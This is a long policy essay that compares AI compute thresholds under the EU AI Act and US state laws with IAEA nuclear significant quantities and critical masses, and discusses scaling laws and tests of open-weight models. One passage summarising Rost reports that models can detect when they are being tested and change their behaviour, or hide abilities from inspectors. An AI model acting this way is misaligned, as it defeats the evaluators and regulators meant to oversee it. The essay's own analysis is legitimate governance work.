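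European law also uses a threshold of this kind for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. The threshold isn't meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

The AI Act follows much of the two-stage scheme, since a provider above 10^25 operations can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. But it also requires providers in the higher class to reduce risks, and on its face this duty depends on the compute count alone. Heim and Koessler argued that the codes of practice, which spell out the Act's duties, should make the required measures depend on evaluation results. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider that notifies the Commission before training has no model to test yet, so it can argue only by comparison with existing models.

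California also applies a second test, but it sorts developers by revenue, whereas Heim and Koessler's second stage sorts models by their abilities.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless model above the threshold, and a false negative is a dangerous model below it. The seven models in this table are invented, and the third column shows what a thorough evaluation would find.

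| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | Threshold at 10^25 | Threshold at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small chat model | 2 × 10^24 | No | Rightly left out | Rightly left out |
| B: small model with much biological data | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | False negative | False negative |
| C: older chat model | 2 × 10^25 | No | False positive | Rightly left out |
| D: translation model | 4 × 10^25 | No | False positive | Rightly left out |
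| E: efficient coding model | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Rightly selected | False negative |
| F: large but unremarkable model | 2 × 10^26 | No | False positive | False positive |
| G: most advanced model | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Rightly selected | Rightly selected |

With the threshold at 10^25, the regulator examines five models, three of them unnecessarily, and misses one dangerous model, B. Raising the threshold to 10^26 cuts the examinations to two and avoids two of the unnecessary ones, but the regulator then also misses a second dangerous model, E.

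To judge that exchange, let *c* be the cost of examining a harmless model and *h* the expected harm from missing a dangerous one. Raising the threshold saves 2*c* but adds *h* in expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if *h* is less than 2*c*. If a missed model could cause a catastrophe, *h* is far larger and the lower threshold is better, as long as the evaluators can examine five models properly. If they have the staff for only two, they may examine all five superficially and could overlook what is wrong with G.

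False positives do much more harm under a ban than under a filter, because the world loses the model itself. An error rate that is acceptable for a filter may therefore be too high for a ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap of 10^24 would prohibit all seven models, including the four harmless ones.

In practice, nobody can test every model below the threshold. Evaluations reveal the false positives, and the developers of those models will probably complain. False negatives stay hidden until someone voluntarily tests a model below the threshold or the model does harm. A regulator that learns only from its own cases will therefore tend to think its threshold is too low.

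Erben and colleagues propose a check that could correct some of this bias. Regulators would investigate any model that performed unusually well for its reported compute. The check is meant to catch developers who under-report their compute, but it would also find honest developers with unusually efficient models, such as E.

### Closer to a significant quantity than to a critical mass

The closest nuclear counterpart to a compute threshold used as a filter is the significant quantity. It differs from a critical mass, which has a physical effect whatever an inspector decides. When inspectors cannot account for a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg), they have a reason to find out where it went, but they do not conclude that the state has built a bomb. Likewise, a regulator has a reason to examine a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and may well find nothing wrong.

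Both administrative numbers also depend partly on how much work inspectors can handle. Erben and colleagues worry about the workload of Europe's evaluators, and Moore has a similar worry about the IAEA's workload.

The IAEA's figure refers to a definite outcome, one nuclear explosive, so critics can compare it with the amount of material a real weapon needs. Nobody has tied 10^25 or 10^26 operations to a definite outcome, such as one pathogen or one cyberattack. Critics can argue that a compute threshold selects too many models or too few, but they cannot show that it misstates the amount of compute needed for a particular harm.

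The compute threshold also differs from the nuclear figure in the purpose that Erben and colleagues give it. If it is meant to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, then whether a model belongs in that group depends on what other developers are training. Eight kilograms of plutonium concern inspectors just as much however much plutonium other states hold.

Compute also does not add up as plutonium does. Two thefts of 4 kg of plutonium make one significant quantity, but two training runs of 5 × 10^24 operations produce two smaller models, which are not equivalent to one model trained with 10^25. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a single larger one, Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest individual total, 10^25, instead of the sum of 10^26, because the combination draws on abilities the models already have and does not necessarily create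 new ones. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute, and it would not work for plutonium, because a safeguards inspector has to count all the material in a store.

### Dangerous models below the threshold

Critics object that a compute filter misses small, dangerous models, such as B in the table. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Pistillo and colleagues warn that small general-purpose models may also come to pose significant risks.

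Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but Pistillo and colleagues count more than 200 that have passed it since.

President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold only for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A developer could have trained a model on every known protein sequence and, by adding enough other data, stayed exempt up to 10^26. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools. Researchers have not established good scaling laws for these tools, and so many organisations can afford the necessary compute that a threshold might be impractical.

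Regulators can designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission may under the AI Act if a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, capabilities and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold does not need to be perfect because officials can add models in this way.

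Designation works only if someone notices the model. A provider below the threshold does not have to report its training run, so the Commission may have to rely on published test results or an alert from its scientific panel. Some of the criteria, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release. A late designation is still useful if a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can add safeguards, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold may be justified for open-weight models, at least for some duties.

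The Commission's power also covers only general-purpose models. A narrow tool for designing proteins may fall outside the higher class however dangerous it is, and other laws would have to cover it. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so officials there could not apply it to B or E.

Liability law has no compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an American court could treat a large amount of training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Worrying test results could support the same argument against the developer of a small model. But courts usually award damages after the harm has occurred, and Heim and Koessler want a measure available beforehand because large-scale harm may be irreversible.

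## The case against the nuclear comparison

Most critics of the nuclear comparison think the IAEA is a poor model for governing AI, whatever compute threshold might trigger an inspection. Others object to the threshold itself, and would do so without the comparison to uranium. Both groups doubt that danger grows with computation in a way that lets lawmakers draw a useful line.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is useful for almost everything and has no essential input that governments can reliably keep from others. They also argue that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

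### No weapons grade for AI

AI has uses in nearly every industry, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters most in world politics as a source of weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* why AI's wider use makes it harder to control. The United States seeks nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which governments receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Those countries get electricity without the processes that make bomb material. AI's beneficial and dangerous uses can't be divided this way, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

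The division between civilian and military nuclear activities is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for power stations, although they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. Still, an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% has good reason to ask what it is for, since few civilian activities need it, whereas a training total of 10^26 operations does not indicate what the model will do.

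This objection is strongest against a ban. Belfield replies that governments already supervise other industries whose products have both good and bad uses, citing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. Chemical inspection is a better precedent than uranium controls for a technology as general as AI, but an article in Lawfare, citing Iran, Syria and Russia, warns that both the nuclear and the chemical inspectorates have had serious difficulties.

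### Scarce material and scarce machines

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. For AI, the closest equivalent is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and they think Chinese companies could eventually learn to make comparable chips. In that case, export controls would delay the spread of AI but not stop it.

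Describing nuclear raw materials as finite and geographically concentrated overstates the contrast between AI and nuclear technology. Many countries can mine or buy natural uranium. The difficulty of enriching uranium or producing plutonium keeps most of them from building a bomb, though Pakistan and North Korea overcame it. Like controls on AI compute, nuclear controls therefore depend on machines that are hard to build, and they delay access to the technology.

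The finished products differ much more. Klyman and Piliero concede that governments can control who has enough chips to train the most advanced models. But many models only a generation behind are free to download. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that these may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If so, a limit on new training would not affect most of the consequential uses.

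Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, were early critics who thought AI too different from nuclear technology for the IAEA's methods to work. Belfield answers the common complaint that AI is intangible software by noting that although a model is a file, training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. He projects that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, tens of millions of chips, and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. He also says his proposals would be much less attractive if scaling stopped working, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Horowitz and Kahn think better algorithms may well loosen the link between chips and performance. The two sides largely agree about what would make chip controls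 fail but disagree about how likely it is.

### Why gradual value matters most for a threshold

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as evidence of the importance governments attach to a first bomb. AI, by contrast, resembles electricity or the combustion engine, whose value to a state depends on how good the state's version of the technology is and how widely the state uses it. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI do not plateau.

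This difference is the strongest of the three objections to a compute threshold, because thresholds suit quantities whose effects change abruptly at some point. Suppose a bomb design needs 5 kg of plutonium. A country with 5 kg can build the bomb and a country with 4 kg can't, so a limit of 4 kg separates two very different situations. Now suppose that a model's danger rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in training compute (an invented figure). Models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations would differ by less than one point, yet only the larger one would fall under the American state laws.

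The gradual rise in danger weakens the case for any particular compute threshold, but it also makes small mistakes in setting one less harmful, at least where the threshold serves only as a filter. If lawmakers choose 10^26 when 8 × 10^25 would have been better, the models they miss are at most about one point less dangerous than a model exactly at the threshold. But if inspectors allowed 6 kg of plutonium instead of 4 kg, the state in the example could build its bomb.

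Horowitz and Kahn write about strategic value to a state, which is not the same as danger. The risk of particular harms may still jump. A model that can guide an amateur through every step of making a pathogen is far more dangerous than one that fails at a single essential step. Horowitz and Kahn also allow that superintelligence, which they call an "ambiguous and unproven concept", might give its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a treaty because it fears a jump of that kind. But a limit can be deliberately set just below a jump only if someone knows where the jump is, and the institute admits that nobody does.

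### An unstable relationship

Speed limits and drink-driving limits draw lines on gradual scales, and they work reasonably well because a given speed or blood alcohol level is about as dangerous this year as last year. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) accepts both examples but argues that the danger associated with a given amount of compute is not stable in this way. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, which summarised her argument for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but anyone can check her evidence.

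Much of that evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

However, training compute depends on the number of training tokens (D) as well as parameters (N), according to the formula C ≈ 6ND. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. Llama therefore took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute performed better, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

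She also objects that none of the policies justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Her test case is the lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, and Hooker sees no sign that it was decidedly riskier than earlier models. The count also ignores what developers use the operations for. If two models take the same amount of compute and only one receives safety training, the same rules apply to both. The count also leaves out the computation used when people run a model, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes as a threat to the whole approach.

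Hooker's statistical explanation is weaker than her evidence. She says that fixed limits suit quantities with a bell-shaped distribution, such as birth weights, and that compute is heavily skewed. But a fixed limit works as long as the same amount keeps having the same effect, whatever the distribution. A drink-driving limit would work just as well if most drivers had drunk nothing and a few had drunk a great deal. Because the effect of a given amount of training compute changes over time, unlike that of plutonium, a compute threshold needs regular revision even if lawmakers choose the right number at the start.

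### Agreement about the danger

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Stewart (2023) argued that urgent threats drove the development of nuclear safeguards, and that states acted together once they agreed on what a threat was and that it was credible. He wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. According to Digital Watch's summary, he would identify such paths before designing controls.

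His point applies to thresholds as well as institutions, because pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control might each require a different amount of compute.

Belfield replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. He expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence where scientists still disagree. On this view, an inspectorate can help create the consensus that Stewart wants to see first. The IAEA's history gives Belfield some support, since its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors and expanded later. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. But the agency's founders had already seen the bombings of Hiroshima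 and Nagasaki, and AI has produced no comparable demonstration of its dangers.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study cited in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Other countries could raise the same objection to a cap on training compute if those that had already trained larger models could keep them. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, uses such cases to answer critics of the nuclear comparison. The comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it may show which policies are likely to fail.

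Some critics say the IAEA has failed. Belfield disagrees, and says most assessments credit it with detecting violations and building agreement on safeguards. Enforcement has been weaker. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. A better significant quantity would not have prevented either outcome, just as a better compute threshold would not make a government obey it.

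### What an inspector has to understand

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that an inspector has to be as capable as an AI model to check what it can do. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can count centrifuges, measure isotope proportions and detect traces of fissile material without being able to design a bomb.

Rost gives two reasons to worry about inspectors who understand less than the model they are testing. First, tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Second, recent models can detect when they are being tested, with an accuracy of up to 80% in research he cites, and may change their behaviour, which such an inspector may not notice. A companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), extends the argument to oversight in general. A parliament can delegate decisions to a central bank because it can judge the results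 and take the power back. Rost doubts that people could do the same with a system far more capable than they are.

Rost's claim that inspectors must be as capable as the models they inspect is too strong. An evaluator can see that a model has broken into a test computer without knowing how to do it herself, and Rost acknowledges in a companion paper research in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger models. The danger is greatest when a model hides an ability or does something whose effects the evaluator cannot recognise.

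Defenders of compute thresholds can accept the rest of the argument and use it to support their case, because counting operations, like weighing uranium, does not require inspectors to be as skilled as the people or machines they inspect. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, and does not need to understand the resulting model.

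Even if auditors can count training operations, experts still have to judge what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do, and judge it again as methods change. A small group of specialists could do this for every auditor, so fewer experts would be needed. But if the group underestimates the latest models, the threshold will be wrong even when auditors apply it correctly.

### What the critics would use instead

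Horowitz and Kahn would rely mainly on standards for particular uses of AI. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models than the IAEA. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. It reviews evidence of safety before a device goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards. It also lets manufacturers specify in advance which software changes will not need a new review. Rost rates the FDA's accountability and its power to correct mistakes as strong, though the agency had not yet authorised a device based on generative AI.

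Sector regulators know what a product is for, which they could not learn from a compute threshold. But they have no control over a model until someone puts it to a particular use, and a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write malicious software will not apply for approval. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies a related gap in British proposals from 2023, which did not deal with dangerous abilities added to a finished model by fine-tuning.

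Klyman and Piliero prefer rules about conduct, such as a promise by the United States and China to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also suggest that states notify each other before large training runs, much as American and Soviet ships had to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments would then have to define "large", and a compute threshold is the obvious way to do it.

Another option is to base duties on measured capability. Hooker would rank models each year by an index that combines compute with tests for the risks that governments fear, and examine the top 5% to 10%. The European Union defines its poverty line similarly, as 60% of median income, so the line moves as incomes do. A relative threshold would make the regulator's workload more predictable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will qualify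 under the EU's fixed compute threshold by the end of 2028. But Hooker's method would select the same share of models each year, however many of them were dangerous. Developers also could not be sure how their models ranked until competitors had released theirs.

Any trigger based on capability loses the early warning that a compute count provides. It also requires someone to test every model that might qualify, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would burden start-ups. Heim and Koessler use both kinds of threshold in their scheme and consider it misguided to ask which is better.

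Lawmakers could also regulate developers by size or spending, as California partly does with its revenue test. Auditors already know how to check revenue, and a company-wide rule can cover everything the developer does with AI, including changes to a model after its initial training. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a particular model is. A well-funded start-up or a government laboratory could train a dangerous one while earning almost nothing.

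Spending on compute is more closely tied to the danger, but a fixed spending threshold becomes more permissive as computing gets cheaper. The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a threshold of $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, that sum would pay for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and if the price halved, it would pay for twice as many. Better training methods also let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Lawmakers could keep lowering the dollar figure, but they would need to track both trends to know by how much.

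## What fixes the number: nuclear physics and scaling laws

A threshold works best when everything below it is safe. A small enough amount of plutonium physically cannot explode, although specialists disagree about how small. Training compute has no comparable guarantee of safety. Developers can predict how a model's error will fall as they add compute, but nobody can calculate from that error whether the model will be able to do something dangerous.

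### Why a small lump cannot explode

A uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some of these split further nuclei, some escape through the surface, and other nuclei absorb a few without splitting. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. When *k* equals 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate and the material is critical. This requires about 40% of the neutrons to split another nucleus.

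Small departures of *k* from 1 compound quickly. Suppose a million neutrons start a chain reaction and *k* stays constant for 100 generations. About 27 neutrons remain at the end if *k* is 0.9, and nearly 14 billion if *k* is 1.1. A lump slightly below the critical mass therefore behaves very differently from one slightly above it, which makes the critical mass a true threshold.

The size of the lump affects *k* because neutrons escape only through the surface. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the surface area but eight times the volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escape. A sphere has the least surface area for its volume, so tables of critical masses usually assume that shape. A "bare" sphere has nothing around it to reflect neutrons back.

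The table compares the critical masses of bare metal spheres with the significant quantities that inspectors use. The critical masses come from the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) and the European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass*.

| Material | Critical mass, National Research Council | Critical mass, European Nuclear Society | IAEA significant quantity |
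|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 10 kg | 10.0 kg | 8 kg (of plutonium) |
| Uranium-233 | 16 kg | 15.8 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 | 48 kg | 46.7 kg | 25 kg (contained in highly enriched uranium) |

Other reference works give about 52 kg for uranium-235, so published values differ by roughly a tenth. Physicists could estimate the critical mass before they had enough material to test it. By early 1943 they had calculated 60 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235, which was 15 to 30% too high by today's values. They needed to know how often neutrons split nuclei, bounce off them or are absorbed by them, and they could measure that with small samples.

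Density changes the critical mass in a way that is easy to derive. In metal at twice the density, a neutron travels on average half as far before it hits a nucleus. The critical radius shrinks in proportion, to half. The sphere then has an eighth of the volume at twice the density, and so a quarter of the mass. In general:

critical mass ∝ 1 / density²

Doubling the density of plutonium-239 would therefore cut its bare critical mass from 10 kg to 2.5 kg.

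Plutonium metal has several crystal forms with different densities, so the same rule applies even without compression. The figure of 10 kg is for a form with a density of 19.6 grams per cubic centimetre. Another form has a density of 15.7, for which the rule predicts a critical mass 56% larger (19.6² ÷ 15.7² ≈ 1.56). The National Research Council gives the difference as about 60%.

Critical mass also depends on the material's composition. A bare sphere of uranium enriched to 45% becomes critical at about 185 kg, and one enriched to just under 20% needs more than 780 kg. The critical mass rises steeply as enrichment falls, but it doesn't jump at the IAEA's 20% threshold.

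### From a critical mass to a weapon

All three significant quantities in the table are smaller than the corresponding bare critical mass, even though they include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing. A bare sphere at normal density is a standard case for comparing materials, but a weapon can use less material. According to the National Research Council, a reflector alone roughly halves the critical mass.

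Criticality alone does not make a weapon. Less than 1 kg of plutonium-239 can become critical when dissolved in water, which slows neutrons down, according to the European Nuclear Society. Plants that handle such solutions have to prevent accidental criticality because the radiation can kill workers. But a nuclear explosion depends on fast neutrons and on assembling the material very quickly, so the smallest critical mass in a reference table isn't the smallest amount useful for a bomb.

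Safeguards officials therefore need to know how much material becomes critical under given conditions, which physicists can calculate. They also have to assume which conditions an adversary could achieve. That assumption depends on how skilled they judge the adversary to be, which explains why two competent organisations use different numbers.

The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium rather than the IAEA's 8 kg because "each organization makes different assumptions about their adversary", according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory report quoted in *DOE* (2021), a post by SRS Watch, a group that monitors a nuclear site in South Carolina.

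When the IAEA worked out how often to inspect each type of plant, it assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. It applied this assumption "regardless of State‑specific factors", so it made no allowance for the lack of expertise in a country with no nuclear industry. The agency has since begun to tailor its inspections to each state's technical capabilities, but it still uses the same significant quantities.

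Some critics think the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should divide both values by about eight, which would lower the one for plutonium to about 1 kg. The technical advisers who recommended the original values in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

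The three plutonium figures of 1, 4 and 8 kg differ by a factor of eight, although none of the three organisations disputes the neutron physics. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about a bomb-maker's skill and about what inspectors should guard against.

Physics limits how far skill can reduce the requirement. Under the density rule, cutting a critical mass to a tenth takes about 3.2 times the density, and cutting it to a hundredth takes ten times. Solid metal strongly resists compression, so each further cut is harder than the last. Engineers also cannot change how many neutrons a plutonium nucleus releases when it splits. Even if the IAEA's figure were eight times too high, a single gram would still be far too little for a weapon.

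A state may ask the IAEA to exempt from safeguards plutonium or enriched uranium that it uses "in gram quantities or less" in instrument sensors. No one, however skilled, could make a bomb from the material in one such sensor.

The significant quantity isn't this safe level, because the Department of Energy's lower figure implies that 7 kg of plutonium may be enough for a weapon. The level at which everyone could rule out a weapon is below all three figures. The IAEA has never needed to determine it exactly, since safeguards cover smaller amounts anyway.

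### What a scaling law predicts

The closest thing to a physical law for training compute is a scaling law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which related the compute used in a model's initial training to its error on text held back from that training. Researchers often write the relationship as a power law:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the average prediction error and C is training compute in FLOP. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can always predict the next word of a text. The positive numbers *a* and *b* determine how large the rest of the error is and how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers train a series of models and choose the values of E, *a* and *b* that best fit the results. They have no theory for calculating these values in advance, whereas physicists could calculate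 the critical mass from measurements on nuclei.

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss. At each position in the test text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 2.08. Researchers then average these losses over the whole text.

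The figures below come from an invented scaling law with E = 1.5, *b* = 0.05, and a loss of 2.0 at 10^24 FLOP. The last column converts each average loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10^25 | 1.95 | 14.3% |
| 10^26 | 1.90 | 15.0% |
| 10^27 | 1.85 | 15.7% |

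Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining error above E, so the step from 10^25 to 10^26 is much like the steps before and after it. A power law has no point like *k* = 1 at which behaviour changes in kind. Studying the curve therefore cannot show lawmakers where to put a threshold.

The density rule is also a power law, but it describes how a threshold set by the chain reaction changes with conditions. The power law for training compute contains no threshold, so any threshold has to come from somewhere else.

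Companies use the curve to predict the error of a large, expensive training run from smaller ones. If the trial runs used between 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP and the planned run will use 10^26, the forecast is for a run with a thousand times more compute than the largest trial run. It may still be accurate, but the company cannot confirm that from the trial runs. The curve also assumes that the developer divides its compute sensibly between model size and training data. A huge model trained on very little text will do worse than the curve predicts.

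Each curve also holds only for one set of methods and data, so MIRI concludes that existing scaling laws cannot precisely forecast what the field as a whole will achieve. It thinks solid predictions might become possible if a treaty effectively stopped progress in algorithms and data.

That condition has a nuclear counterpart. A critical mass depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings, much as the result of 10^25 training operations depends on the training method. But the nuclear possibilities are better known, because a physicist can calculate how the critical mass changes with the density and the reflector. A regulator can assume that a developer uses the best published methods, but cannot calculate the effect of methods that nobody has invented yet.

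### From prediction error to a dangerous ability

A compute threshold based on danger requires a second inference, from a model's error to its capabilities. MIRI calls cross-entropy loss "itself meaningless" for this purpose. In the invented example above, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 15.0%. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether either model can break into a bank's computers.

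One reason is that the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose that one token in a million comes from text about exploiting software flaws (an invented figure). If a model halved its loss on those tokens and stayed the same on everything else, the average would change by less than one part in a million. A developer watching the overall curve would miss the change, even though the model had greatly improved at a dangerous skill. The loss can also fall without the model becoming more dangerous, for example when it gets better at predicting sports reports.

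Another is that many harmful tasks have a long series of steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt, so a modest improvement at each step can make a model much more likely to complete the task. If a model attempts an attack with 32 steps, has the same probability of success at each one, and cannot retry, it completes the attack about 3% of the time at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 73% at 99%.

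This example gives some support to the idea of a threshold, because the danger rises sharply over a narrow range of skill. But the threshold is hard to find, because the sharp rise comes at a lower skill level for a 10-step attack than for a 32-step one, and at a still lower level if the model can retry a failed step or a person can help with the hardest ones. A scaling law would not locate the rise in any of these cases.

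In 2023 work that MIRI mentions, Barnett and Besiroglu tried to connect the two through "indistinguishability", which is roughly how far a model's output can pass for the real thing. If nobody could tell a model's research papers from those of expert biologists, we could reasonably assume that the model could help with dangerous biology. But a model might provide that help long before its papers were convincing. The method could at best suggest an amount of compute that is enough to make a model dangerous, and a safe threshold has to be too low for that.

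The other approach is to measure how scores on practical tests rise with compute or fall as loss increases, as Pimpale and colleagues did in 2025. This avoids having to interpret what a given loss means. It works only if the test measures the ability that regulators fear, which MIRI calls "notoriously difficult" to ensure. A model may score well on exam questions about viruses but be useless in a laboratory, or the reverse.

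Nuclear officials must also make an uncertain second inference, from critical mass to a usable weapon, but they can rely on a necessary condition: a lump of plutonium that nobody can make critical cannot explode. AI researchers know of no such condition. They cannot say what prediction error a model must reach before it can find flaws in software, or how much compute it needs to get there.

A model trained with a million operations, which a phone can perform in less than a second, will not threaten anyone, but existing thresholds don't establish how much larger a training run could be and still be safe. MIRI's draft treaty leaves runs below 10^22 operations unrestricted, partly so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users will not cross the limit by mistake. MIRI describes its ban at 10^24 operations as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with less, using the methods that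 exist when the treaty begins.

### Better models with less compute

If scaling laws cannot support the second inference, records of real models might. A threshold would be easier to defend if models trained with similar compute had similar abilities and models trained with more compute were reliably more capable. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows large exceptions to both patterns.

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that it was the best open pretrained model of its time and used about a tenth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3, the next best. Epoch AI credits three changes to the model's design. One shrinks the stored record of earlier tokens, another improves how the model selects which parameters to use on each token, and the third trains it to predict several tokens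 ahead.

The European threshold falls between the largest Llama 3.1 model (3.8 × 10^25 operations) and DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24). The law therefore presumes that the Llama model poses a systemic risk, but not that DeepSeek-V3 does, even though DeepSeek-V3 is the stronger model. One pair of models isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and Epoch AI picked this pair because it was remarkable. But a tenfold reduction in training compute is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds.

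DeepSeek then trained the model further to reason through problems step by step and released the result as R1. MIRI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total. According to Epoch AI, R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Both models also use a lot of computation when they answer questions, so training compute accounts for only part of what they can do.

The amount of compute used to train o1 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists it among the models that passed the European threshold, but marks the entry as speculative. The same list gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, all rated low precision. Only a few entries, such as 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, are rated high precision.

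Some of these estimates assume that compute predicts ability, so they cannot be used to test whether it does. The developers of many closed models do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 1.5 Pro's compute from the model's benchmark scores, and it placed GPT-4.1 above 10^25 partly because that model outperformed GPT-4.5. This method is reasonable for guessing which models a law covers, but it would overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient methods.

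### Official tests of open-weight models

Benchmarks of general ability say little about danger, so tests of specific harmful skills are better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

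The institute used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of code does. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest were for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model from China, matched closed models released four months before it.

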